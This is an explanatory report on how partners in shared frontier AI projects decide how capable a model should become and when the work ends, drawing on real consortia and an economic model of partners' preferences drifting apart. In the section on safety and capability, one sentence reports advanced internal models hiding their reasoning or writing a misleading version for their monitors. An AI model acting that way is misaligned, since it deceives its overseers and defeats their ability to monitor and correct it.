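# Decision rules for the scope of shared frontier AI projects

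## Shared AI projects and the choice of how far they go

A shared frontier AI project is an effort by two or more organisations to build one AI system together, where "frontier" means at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The partners can be companies, governments, universities or a mix of these. They pool the computing power ("compute"), data, skilled staff and money needed to train a large model. Much cooperation in AI is more limited than this. For example, developers who agree on common safety standards still train their own models and can decide when to stop without anyone else's consent.

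Partners in a shared AI project must settle how capable the system should become, how much safety work has to come first, and when the work is done. Together these choices make up the project's *scope*, or how far it goes before it counts as complete. Partners who agree about scope at the start may disagree two years later, and the outcome then depends a good deal on who has the right to decide.

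### Why anyone would pool

States consider sharing a frontier AI project mostly because of the cost of building one alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized states that could produce frontier models jointly but probably not alone. A year earlier, *CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), made the same case for Europe, concluding that competing in large general-purpose models requires more investment than any single European government or company could make. CFG's later plan, *Building CERN for AI*, estimates the cost at €30 to 35 billion over three years.

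Fear of losing access is a newer reason. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force a temporary shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading model, because of domestic cybersecurity concerns. Allied countries lost access too, and Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that nobody in Washington had seriously considered them. He argues that if frontier systems bring decisive power and American policy stays this volatile, a state that wants real independence has to own such a system. He is pessimistic about this, since middle powers have tried for years without getting close to the frontier, and he still thinks their best option is to bargain for access to American AI.

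Some people want to pool frontier efforts for safety. The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants governments and companies to explore merging these efforts into a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent. This plan is for the leaders as much as for those behind them, and it doesn't fit easily with the other two motives. A state that joins to catch up has reason to want more capability soon, while one that joins to calm a race may be content to stop early, yet both could sign the same agreement.

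### The forms it takes

The simplest form is a deal between companies, and the best-known example is the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. A larger one is the Nemotron Coalition, which the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced on 16 March with eight AI labs as members. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* describes an uneven division of labour. Nvidia and the French developer Mistral build the base model on Nvidia's cloud, and the other members help during post-training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from its bulk data. For example, Cursor, which makes coding software, contributes performance benchmarks, and LangChain contributes tests of how well the model uses tools.

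In a publicly backed consortium, a government or the European Commission picks the builders or supplies part of the resources. The Commission ran a competition in 2026 and chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that EUROPA's task is to produce an openly available model that works in all 24 official EU languages. Later that year, on 2 December, seven states launched the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* explains that a public consortium will own the initiative's non-profit laboratory.

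Project Tapestry is an open-model alliance. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, announced it in April 2026 with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science advisor. The members share only an open base model, built with more compute, data and expertise than any of them could typically assemble alone. Each member adapts the base model to its own language, laws and industries, and keeps control of its version and its data. Thirty AI specialists from the US, France, India, Vietnam, Japan and elsewhere met in Paris in May to start the technical work. In June the AI Alliance (2026) added that BharatGen, an Indian AI company, would anchor India's part and help lead the work on distributed training, in which computers in many places train one model. A national innovation centre and the technology company FPT are involved from Vietnam. LeCun describes Tapestry as a test of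 whether frontier AI can work as open infrastructure, which is a fair description of a project at this early stage.

Treaty bodies have so far only been proposed. The most centralised design is in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024). One facility would host all frontier training runs and distribute the finished models under the supervision of an international agency. Import restrictions on chips would give the agency enforcement power, because only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe practice could accumulate large amounts of compute. Other designs are hybrids. Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international lab with public and private backers, and another proposal is modelled on the constitution of Intelsat, the organisation that states set up to run communications satellites.

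Many of these plans are called a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries created the original by pooling their resources under a binding treaty, since none could match the US or the Soviet Union alone, as Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* recounts. The label has no single meaning when applied to AI. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found overlapping and competing accounts of what such a body would do, and sorted them into five concepts. It then proposed judging each concept with Porter's five forces, a business-school method that looks at pressure from rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and buyers.

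Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ even on whether the body would build anything. A comment under the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which its writer drafted with the AI model Claude, cites a catalogue by the Simon Institute, a policy organisation, of 14 proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. Some are for a public counterweight to commercial labs, some for an international institute that tests other people's models, some for more computing capacity in Europe, and some for a joint project to build frontier models. When Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a CERN for AI in 2025, she had very large data centres in mind. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, a Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic. Members of a testing institute or a data centre have to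 settle budgets and priorities, but they never have to agree on when a common model is good enough.

### Are the leading developers building together?

As of early December 2026, public reporting shows no joint training run among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest public models. The Nemotron Coalition comes closest to joint frontier training, but none of the three belongs to it.

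The three do cooperate on other matters. They share information about rivals who copy their models by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes how an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, coordinates this. A plan for a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI became public in September 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The same month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). All of these efforts concern rules for separate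 projects.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the chief executives have too much ego to merge their companies, and that even Mistral, which is well behind the leaders, would refuse to be absorbed into a consortium. Mistral is, however, co-developing the Nemotron base model, and it kept releasing its own models in the autumn of 2026. A company can evidently share one model without giving up its independence. Sharing a model is a far smaller step than merging, and a likelier starting point for any shared project among the leaders.

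### What scope covers

In a 2019 economic model of joint projects, not about AI, Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert call scope "scale" and measure it as a single number, the total work required. The project produces benefits only once the partners' combined effort reaches the agreed amount. For an AI project, that number has to represent at least five decisions.

The first is the *target capability*. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends that middle powers pool their money and talent in an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, because the aim is to keep the market competitive, not to win. This target moves whenever the leaders advance, so partners who adopt it commit to work with no fixed limit. EUROPA has a firmer target, a model with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside an AI system). But parameter count measures size, so a consortium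 could meet the target and still disagree about whether the model is capable enough.

Partners also have to decide how much safety work must come before completion. Companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks are intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A shared project could include such a threshold in its definition of "finished", so that a model that performs well but fails its risk tests remains incomplete. Partners who want the same capabilities might then still disagree by many months about how long testing should take.

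Partners also choose which domains the system should serve. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, agreed with Mistral in October 2026 to build Flare, a model for collider physics that will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions. That is a very narrow domain for a foundation model, yet Marchandon notes in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that both sides already see later uses in other sciences. A limit on subject matter can shift even if the model gets no bigger. Other partners have limited their projects to one industry. In December, BMW, Siemens and Mistral promised to develop models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulation, one of several pledges reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

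*Release* is part of a project's scope because a model that the public can download needs different preparation from one that stays inside a guarded facility. Nvidia plans to publish the Nemotron base model once it is complete. Under the Future of Life Institute's design, models would leave the central facility only with supervision. Open release is the only choice on this list that partners cannot reverse, because they cannot recall copies from other people's computers.

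The last consideration is the *end point*, which can be hard to identify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sketches an American-led project with allied states and companies that would begin with a pilot, scale up gradually in light of the results, and later merge with the remaining projects. This project could be considered complete when the pilot works or when no rival project is left outside. A partner who joined for the pilot could reasonably disagree with one who joined for the merger about which of these is the end point.

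Adding all this up as "total work" makes the problem tractable but leaves out disagreements about which work to do. A partner who wants six more months of safety tests and one who wants six more months of capability training both want a larger project, though they may be bitterly opposed.

### Who gets to decide

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, start training a model together in January. Every month of work makes the model more capable and costs both companies money. Alder wants to finish in April and Birch in September.

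A *decision right* is the authority to settle a particular question, in this case when training ends. Partners can assign these rights separately, so Birch might decide when training ends while Alder decides whether to release the model.

Under a *sole decision* rule, one partner alone sets the scope. Economists call this dictatorship, which they use as a neutral term. If Birch holds the right to decide, training runs until September, even if Alder wants to stop in May.

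*Unanimity* means that every partner must agree, but the contract must also specify what they must agree to. If Alder wants to end the project in April and Birch wants to continue until September, requiring both to consent to *stop* lets Birch keep the project going until September, while requiring both to consent to *continue* lets Alder end it in April.

*Commitment* is the ability to fix a decision about scope so that nobody can reopen it later. Suppose the two companies compromise in January on the end of June. That date is final only if they can commit to it. Otherwise, they can reopen the question in April or May, and whoever holds the decision right at that point can choose a different date.

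*Formal control* is the right, under the rules, to decide when the project ends. *Effective control* is having one's preference carried out, whoever holds that right. For example, Birch might again have formal control while Alder employs most of the engineers. In April, Alder moves its best people to other work. Progress becomes very slow, so Birch sees no point in paying for five more months and declares the model finished. Alder had effective control because the project ended when Alder wanted, even though Birch made the decision.

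The founding documents of real projects can leave much of this open. According to the AI Alliance's launch statement, a board of representatives from major contributing organisations will govern Project Tapestry. The statement gives no voting rule, so it does not settle whether one member could halt a training run that the others want to extend. A voting rule would not settle everything either, because members keep control of their own data. A member that loses a vote may still be able to withhold data needed for the next stage of training.

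## Why partners' preferred scope drifts apart as work proceeds

From the first day, Alder and Birch, the two companies in the example above, wanted to finish on different dates. Two partners can disagree about scope even if they want the same thing from the project and know everything about each other. They will disagree from the start if one partner's costs are lower, relative to what it stands to gain, than the other's, and the disagreement will widen as they work.

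In *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2019) derive this drift from a model of joint projects with two partners. Their main example is the GATT, the trade agreement that member countries extended through years-long rounds of negotiation. Their slides on an early version of the model (2016) also mention the International Space Station, which cost its partners about $150 billion. Applying the model to a shared AI project assumes that the project has the same structure, which is only partly true.

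Economists have studied joint projects since at least the early 1990s, mostly to find out whether partners would finish them. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models partners who take turns making contributions they cannot get back, and finds that some socially desirable projects are never completed. *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) finds that, given a long horizon, patient partners with similar preferences can essentially complete a project through many contributions. Most of this work took the size of the project as given, whereas Bowen and colleagues let the partners choose it and allowed them to differ from one another.

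### The model

Progress on the project, q, starts at 0. At every moment each partner chooses how much effort to put in, and q rises at a rate equal to the sum of the two efforts. The project is complete when q reaches the scope, Q.

Effort a reduces a partner's payoff by γa²/2 per unit of time, where γ can differ between partners. Working twice as hard makes this reduction four times as large. A partner therefore prefers to spread its work over time and would never do the whole project in one burst.

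When the project is finished, each partner receives αQ, where α is its stake and Q is the project's scope. A partner with a stake of 0.5 in a project of scope 10 therefore receives 5. Neither partner receives anything from an unfinished project. Both discount the future at the same rate r, so if r is 0.1 per year, a reward due in a year is worth about 10% less than the same reward today. A larger scope brings a larger reward but requires more work and a longer wait.

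The important quantity is γ/α, the cost of effort relative to the stake. The low-cost partner is the one with the lower ratio, which may be low because the work is easy for that partner or because it has a lot to gain. In an AI project, the low-cost partner could be a developer that already has the chips and staff, or one that expects to earn more than its partner from the finished model.

Each partner's best effort depends on what the other will do, so Bowen and colleagues predict both partners' efforts together, using *Markov perfect equilibrium*. "Markov" means that effort depends only on how much progress the project has made, so a partner who slacked off last month isn't punished for it this month. "Perfect" means that, to rule out empty threats, each partner's plan must be a best response to the other's at every stage, including stages the project would reach only if somebody made a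 mistake.

Finding the equilibrium takes a little algebra. Let J(q) be what the rest of the project is worth to a partner when progress stands at q, after subtracting the effort it still has to make. A bit more progress raises this value by the slope J′(q), and a bit more effort costs γa. The partner works up to the point where the two are equal, so a = J′(q)/γ. Substituting this back gives an equation for each partner:

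rJ = γa²/2 + γab

Here a is the partner's own effort and b is the other partner's. The first term is the value of the partner's own work minus the effort it takes. The second is the value of the other partner's work, which the partner gets without effort. At completion, J must equal αQ.

Bowen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed scope, there is exactly one equilibrium of this kind in which the values change smoothly (their Proposition 1). In that equilibrium, both partners work from start to finish with steadily rising effort if the scope is small enough, and neither ever begins if it is too large.

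### Who does the remaining work

Partners work harder as the project progresses because they put in effort throughout but are rewarded only at the end. Early on, the reward is distant and therefore discounted more, so finishing sooner is worth less than it is near the end. Georgiadis (2014), in *Projects and Team Dynamics*, finds the same pattern in a team whose progress is partly random, and notes that when one member works harder today, everyone has a stronger reason to work tomorrow because the project is likely to be closer to completion.

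The low-cost partner works harder at every stage, and its effort also rises faster (Proposition 2). The proof shows that each partner's effort rises with progress at a rate proportional to the square of that effort, with the same multiplier for both partners. A partner working twice as hard as the other therefore increases its effort four times as fast. As a result, the low-cost partner's share of the current work keeps growing until the project ends.

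Bowen and colleagues also show in Proposition 2 that the low-cost partner gets less out of the project per unit of stake than the high-cost partner does, a result they call perhaps surprising. Both wait equally long for the reward, but the high-cost partner can rely on the low-cost partner to do more of the work. The low-cost partner puts in so much more effort that its total cost is higher, even though each unit of effort costs it less relative to its stake.

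The partners initially disagree about scope because extra scope means extra work, and the low-cost partner bears more of the cost relative to its stake. It therefore prefers a smaller project. The disagreement widens as progress accumulates, with the low-cost partner's ideal scope shrinking and the high-cost partner's growing (Proposition 3). Each partner has a stopping point, after which it would rather finish at once than continue, and the low-cost partner reaches its own first.

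Economists call such preferences *time-inconsistent*, meaning that a partner's favourite plan changes although it has learned nothing new. Bowen and colleagues explain the change by who will do the remaining work. The low-cost partner's share keeps growing, so it will do more of the second half of the project than it did of the first. Additional scope therefore looks more expensive to it at the midpoint than it did at the beginning, while the high-cost partner, whose share is falling, sees additional scope as cheaper.

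The drift must come from something about having a partner, because a partner working alone would keep the same ideal scope throughout. Sunk costs alone cannot explain it, since work already done stops counting against a larger project in both cases.

The equations in the proof of Proposition 3 show that scope affects how hard the partners work long before the project ends. Suppose the partners are heading for the low-cost partner's ideal scope. A slightly larger scope would make the high-cost partner work harder in the early stages, because it has more to look forward to and expects plenty of help. This early help is one reason for the low-cost partner to prefer a larger project. Once the early stages have passed, that reason is gone, so the low-cost partner wants a smaller project than before.

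If the partners are working toward the high-cost partner's ideal scope, a slightly larger scope would make the low-cost partner work less in the early stages, because it already thinks the project is too large. At the start, this gives the high-cost partner a reason not to ask for a larger scope. Later that reason disappears, so the high-cost partner asks for more.

The extreme case is a manager who chooses the scope and does none of the work. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2014), in *Project design with limited commitment and teams*, study such a manager overseeing a team of identical workers. For the manager, the only drawback of a larger project is a longer wait. The workers speed up as they approach the end, so the wait for one more feature gets shorter while the feature remains just as valuable, and the manager keeps wanting to add to the project. To illustrate this, they cite reports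 that Steve Jobs kept changing the requirements for the first iPod, complaining about its volume and the speed of its menu. They call this evidence anecdotal, and perfectionism would explain it equally well. But in the model, a manager can behave this way without being a perfectionist or changing his mind about what a feature is worth.

### Equal partners and the factor of three

If the two partners have the same ratio of cost to stake, the drift vanishes. Bowen and colleagues show that both then want a scope of

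3α/(2γr)

and go on wanting it until they get there. A partner working alone, with the same stake and the same costs, wants

α/(2γr)

and doesn't change its mind either. So the arrival of an identical partner makes the ideal project three times as large. One might have expected it to double.

To see where the three comes from, consider a partner working alone and deciding whether to continue for one more moment. Each additional unit of scope will bring it α, so it raises its effort a until the marginal cost, γa, equals α, which gives a = α/γ. Progress at this pace is worth α²/γ per unit of time, and the effort costs half of that, leaving a net gain of α²/(2γ). Continuing also delays the αQ that the partner could collect now, which costs it rαQ per unit of time. The partner should stop when the net gain no longer exceeds this cost of delay, which happens at Q = α/(2γr).

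If an identical partner joins and works at the same pace, its progress is also worth α²/γ to the first partner, which expends no effort on it. The first partner's net gain is therefore α²/(2γ) from its own work plus α²/γ from the other's. This is three times its net gain from working alone, so it is worth continuing until the project is three times as large.

The same reasoning works for bigger teams. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang's formulas for n identical workers imply that each would want a project 2n − 1 times as large as it would want alone, if its stake stays the same. With ten workers, that is nineteen times.

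The proviso fits a public good, where one partner's benefit takes nothing from another's. If the partners divide a fixed reward, each one's stake falls as the group grows. Two equal partners who split the reward would want a project only one and a half times as large as a sole owner with the same costs would want, and adding more partners would never bring the figure to two. An AI model that every member can use freely is closer to a public good, while a commercial model whose revenue the members divide is closer to a fixed reward.

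By the formulas in Bowen and colleagues, equal partners would never begin a project four or more times as large as their shared ideal.

### A worked case

Bowen and colleagues plot the preferences of two unequal partners as curves in one example. Each partner has a stake of 0.5, and the discount rate is 0.1. The low-cost partner has γ = 0.5 and the high-cost partner has γ = 1, so the same effort costs the high-cost partner twice as much. The numbers that follow are calculated from the paper's equations.

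By the formula above, the low-cost partner, which finds the work easier, would want a scope of 5 if it worked alone, and the high-cost partner would want 2.5. The order reverses when they work together, with the low-cost partner wanting a scope of about 10.1 at the start of the project and the high-cost partner about 12.0.

Both figures are much higher than what the partners would choose alone, because each now gets help, though not equally. The low-cost partner would want 15 if its partner were just like itself, but with a weaker partner it wants only 10.1. Having a stronger partner raises the high-cost partner's preference to 12.0, from the 7.5 it would want with a partner like itself.

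Suppose the partners settle on a scope of 10. At the start, the low-cost partner's effort is about 0.47 and the high-cost partner's about 0.27, so the low-cost partner does 64% of the work. By the end, their efforts are about 1.07 and 0.39, and the low-cost partner's share is 73%. Costs diverge further because they depend on the square of effort, and the low-cost partner's cost rises from about one and a half times the other's to nearly four times. Each partner receives 5 on completion. After subtracting effort costs and discounting for the wait, the project is worth about 1.2 to the low-cost partner at the start and 1.6 to the high-cost partner.

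Here too, scope has a small effect on early effort. If the partners aimed for 12 instead of 10, the high-cost partner would begin with about 3% more effort and the low-cost partner with about 2% less.

The stopping points come from the partners' efforts at the moment of completion. Write x for a partner's stake divided by its cost, α/γ, which is 1 for the low-cost partner and 0.5 for the high-cost partner. At completion, each partner's effort equals some number h times the square root of the scope. The two values of h solve

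rx₁ = h₁²/2 + h₁h₂

rx₂ = h₂²/2 + h₁h₂

which gives h₁ ≈ 0.340 and h₂ ≈ 0.124. A partner is indifferent between stopping and continuing when its effort at completion equals x, as in the calculation for a partner working alone. The stopping point is therefore (x/h)². That comes to about 8.7 for the low-cost partner and 16.2 for the high-cost partner. An appendix to the paper prints 16.16 for the latter, which agrees.

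Each stopping point equals the scope that partner would want if working alone, plus the other partner's effort at that stage divided by the discount rate. This is 5 plus 0.37/0.1 for the low-cost partner and 2.5 plus 1.37/0.1 for the high-cost partner. Most of the scope the high-cost partner wants is therefore work that the low-cost partner will do.

Between the start and the stopping points, the ideal scopes move like this:

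| Progress so far | Low-cost partner's ideal scope | High-cost partner's ideal scope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 13.1 |
| 8.7 | finish at once | 14.0 |
| 16.2 | finish at once | finish at once |

At the start the partners are less than 2 units apart, and a compromise at 11 would leave neither much worse off. When progress reaches 8.7 they are more than 5 units apart, though neither has received bad news or behaved badly. The low-cost partner now wants a smaller scope than it did at the start, and the high-cost partner wants a larger one than it did. Between 8.7 and 16.2, the low-cost partner wants to finish and the high-cost partner wants to continue. The outcome depends on the decision rule and on whether they can hold each other to an earlier agreement.

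In the table, the high-cost partner's ideal scope changes more, rising by about 4 units over the whole project, while the low-cost partner's falls by less than 1.5. These amounts come from one case with a particular set of costs and stakes. Bowen and colleagues prove only the directions of these changes.

### How far the result carries

For unequal partners, even the proof of which direction each partner's preferred scope moves in assumes that a partner's payoff curves downwards as scope increases, so that it has a single peak. Bowen and colleagues know this holds for equal partners, and therefore for nearly equal ones. For other partners, they rely on simulations with various costs and discount rates, which suggest that it holds generally.

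Real projects don't advance as smoothly as the one in this model. When Bowen and colleagues add random shocks to progress, they can still prove that the low-cost partner works harder, raises its effort faster and gets less per unit of stake. They cannot prove that the partners' ideal scopes drift apart, but their simulations show the same drift as the model without shocks. Since the cause is also the same, there is little reason to doubt it.

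The evidence for larger groups is thinner, consisting of one simulated example with four partners who have equal stakes and whose effort costs double from each to the next. Partners with lower effort costs have a smaller ideal scope, and all four ideals change as the work proceeds. Bowen and colleagues give no general rule for which way the ideals of the partners in the middle will move, though those partners may matter most in a group that decides by vote.

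Bowen and colleagues prove their results about effort and payoffs for squared effort costs and for a broad family of other cost functions in which each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The main condition is that costs must not curve upwards more steeply than an exponential.

This can change, however, if each additional unit of effort costs the same. *Collaboration between and within groups* (Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar, 2026) studies this case with two groups working on a project of fixed size. In each period, one randomly chosen person may contribute. The groups then take turns doing all or nearly all of the work. Caring more about completion can determine which group does the last stretch, but it doesn't affect the pattern of turns before that. This pattern depends on the sizes of the groups and how often their members are chosen.

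Iaryczower and colleagues do not examine what scope each group would prefer, so they do not directly contradict the drift result. But the usual explanation for drift is that one partner's share of the work rises steadily, and in their model it doesn't. Bowen and colleagues' model is closer to a project in which partners work side by side and each finds it harder to add more people and machines at short notice, while Iaryczower and colleagues' model is closer to one that advances when somebody has a good idea.

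A more serious problem is the assumption that partners ignore the past. Bowen and colleagues also consider partners who remember it. These partners put in the efforts that are jointly best, and if either falls short, both return to the selfish behaviour described above. This arrangement isn't always possible, because a partner with little or no stake would have no reason to keep to it. Where it is possible, simulations suggest that *both* partners want to extend the project as it progresses.

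Which partner wants the smaller project can also change. Suppose two partners have equal costs but unequal stakes. If they ignore the past, the one with the larger stake does more of the work and wants the smaller project. If they cooperate in this way, in the simulations the partner with the *smaller* stake wants the smaller project, because it has to work as hard as the other for less reward.

This kind of cooperation depends on noticing quickly when a partner slacks off, which is easy in the model because progress is perfectly predictable. Partners who share an AI computing cluster could measure one another's contributions of chips fairly well, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a partner had sent its best researchers. The opposite drift is therefore a better prediction for partnerships where effort is hard to observe or trust is low.

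The drift also depends partly on the assumption that a project yields no benefits before completion. Georgiadis finds that his main results about effort still hold if a project produces some income along the way as well as a reward at the end. But Iaryczower and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that in models where benefits come only along the way, contributions now lead to less effort later. That removes the acceleration on which the drift depends. Bowen and colleagues' model would therefore be a poor fit for a consortium that releases a usable AI model every few months. It fits better if the members get little until one large AI model is ready.

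In the model, both partners know each other's costs. If they did not, the low-cost partner might pretend its costs were high and do less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its ideal scope could then be larger, because its share of the work would be smaller, but they leave this case for future research.

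## How differing safety and capability priorities change the preferred scope

In Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert's model, partners who differ only in their effort costs and the size of their stakes increasingly disagree about scope, even though neither fears what they are building. Partners in a frontier AI project may also disagree about how much a more capable system is worth and how much damage it could do.

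Giving a cautious partner a small stake in the model, though the obvious approach, reverses its preference about scope. A small stake makes it a high-cost partner, and according to Bowen and colleagues, high-cost partners want a larger project. A partner that cares little about the result is content to let the project continue, but a cautious partner fears the result and wants the project to end.

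The problem remains if expected harm grows in proportion to scope, because the harm then only reduces a partner's stake. A partner that gains 0.5 from each unit of scope and expects 0.1 of harm from it has a stake of 0.4. Caution has a separate effect only if harm grows faster than the benefits. This is a reasonable assumption for frontier AI if each gain in capability adds more to the difficulty of controlling the system than the previous gain did.

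### Two readings of scope

"Scope" can mean the capability level at which training stops or the safety work that the partners must complete before release. A cautious partner wants a lower capability level and more safety work, because it expects added capability to increase harm and safety work to prevent some of it. A bold partner expects little harm in any case, so it sees extra capability mostly as gain and extra safety work mostly as delay.

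Suppose Alder wants 5 units of capability work and 4 of safety work, while Birch wants 8 and 1. Both want 9 units in total, but Alder would want to stop training while Birch still wanted to continue, and would later want to keep testing after Birch was ready to finish.

The two readings also affect each other. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the safety that a given budget buys as proportional to p^(−θ), where p is the system's performance and θ measures how strongly safety and performance conflict. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that the same money buys. The paper calls this extra cost a "safety tax". So if Birch wins the argument about capability, Alder will ask for even more safety work.

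Safety and capability don't always conflict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that safer designs can reduce performance, but gives an example of one that improves both. Models that reason step by step in words perform better, and they are easier to oversee because people can read their reasoning. The oversight benefit may not last. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

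### Adding harm to the model

A small calculation shows how much caution can matter. It is an illustration and does not come from Bowen and colleagues. Let V(Q) be what a partner working alone receives on completion, after subtracting the harm it expects. The earlier calculation for such a partner still holds, with V in place of αQ and V′, the value of one more unit of scope, in place of α. The ideal scope is therefore the point where

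V′² = 2rγV

Take the low-cost partner from the earlier worked case, with α = γ = 0.5 and r = 0.1. Without harm, V is 0.5Q, and the equation gives an ideal scope of 5, as it did before. Now subtract 0.02Q² for expected harm, so that V = 0.5Q − 0.02Q² and V′ = 0.5 − 0.04Q. The equation becomes

0.0036Q² − 0.09Q + 0.25 = 0

and its relevant solution is about 3.2. (The other is about 21.8, but by then additional scope makes the partner worse off.)

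At a scope of 3.2, expected harm removes only about 13% of the benefit, yet the ideal scope has fallen by more than a third. This is because the choice of scope depends on the value of the last unit, which has fallen by about a quarter, and the net gain from working falls with the square of that value. If the partner fears harm more and subtracts 0.05Q² instead, its ideal scope is about 2.1.

This partner does want capability. If effort and waiting had no downside, it would continue until the scope reached 12.5, where one more unit does as much harm as good. Its ideal scope also stays the same throughout the project because the equation doesn't include progress to date, so caution alone doesn't change a partner's preferences over time.

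### The four combinations

A partner can have low or high costs and be cautious or bold. Depending on how scope is interpreted, its costs and priorities may push its ideal scope in the same direction or in opposite directions. The table covers cases where the low-cost partner does more of both the safety work and the training.

| Partner | Capability level | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost, cautious | Both push it down | Cost pushes it down, caution pushes it up |
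| Low-cost, bold | Cost pushes it down, boldness pushes it up | Both push it down |
| High-cost, cautious | Cost pushes it up, caution pushes it down | Both push it up |
| High-cost, bold | Both push it up | Cost pushes it up, boldness pushes it down |

The two partners from the earlier worked case show how large these effects can be for the capability level. Their costs and stakes are unchanged, but a cautious partner now subtracts 0.02Q² from its reward and a bold one subtracts nothing. Solving the model's equations with these rewards gives the following ideal scopes at the start and stopping points.

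| Who is cautious | Low-cost partner: ideal at start | Low-cost partner: stopping point | High-cost partner: ideal at start | High-cost partner: stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.1 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| Low-cost partner only | 5.5 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| High-cost partner only | 7.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Both | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

When the low-cost partner is cautious and the high-cost partner is bold, the distance between their ideal scopes shrinks from 7.5 units to 4.7, even though they differ in both cost and priorities. In proportion to the size of the project, the distance grows slightly. The low-cost partner's ideal scope falls by almost half. The bold partner's also falls, from 12.0 to 7.0, although it has no safety concerns, because most of the scope it wanted was work that the other partner would do, and a cautious partner won't do as much.

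When only the high-cost partner is cautious, the two forces nearly cancel. The partners begin 0.3 units apart instead of almost 2, and the high-cost partner is now the one that wants less. A government with little compute and a strong fear of accidents might therefore agree quite easily with a large, confident developer about how capable their model should be. But they would disagree about testing, because both forces make the government want more of it and the developer want less.

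Cost doesn't always determine which way a partner's preferred scope drifts, either. In every row, the partner that wants the smaller project at the start comes to want an even smaller one, and in the third row this is the high-cost partner. These figures are for a single level of caution. With a milder fear of harm, the low-cost partner would want the smaller project, as in the original model.

The assumption that one partner is cheaper at everything may also be wrong. A government testing institute could be slow and expensive at training models but very good at finding their faults, which would make it the high-cost partner for capability work and the low-cost partner for safety work. It would therefore do most of the testing, which would give it a reason to want less testing than its caution alone suggests.

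### Models of racing and safety

Most formal work on AI and safety is about rivals, and it usually assumes that they all fear disaster equally. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to another team. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

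If capability also ranges from 0 to 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 that know neither their own capability nor each other's, because each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. If the two original teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to two thirds.

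Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, which removes rivals and can reduce enmity. Every team in their model rates success at 1 and disaster at 0, so merged teams would have no reason to disagree about safety. Partners with different fears would still disagree about it within the joint project, even though the merger was meant to improve safety.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models something closer to a joint project. A general developer invests first, a specialist then builds on its technology, and the two share the revenue. Each chooses how much performance and how much safety to contribute, so the model separates the two readings of scope. However, both developers care about safety only as far as it affects revenue or a regulator requires it, and they contribute one after the other rather than at the same time.

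A cautious partner can demand more safety research or slower capability progress, and these may have very different effects. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares them for three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability to about 54%. A rule limiting capability research at all three labs lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to about 4%.

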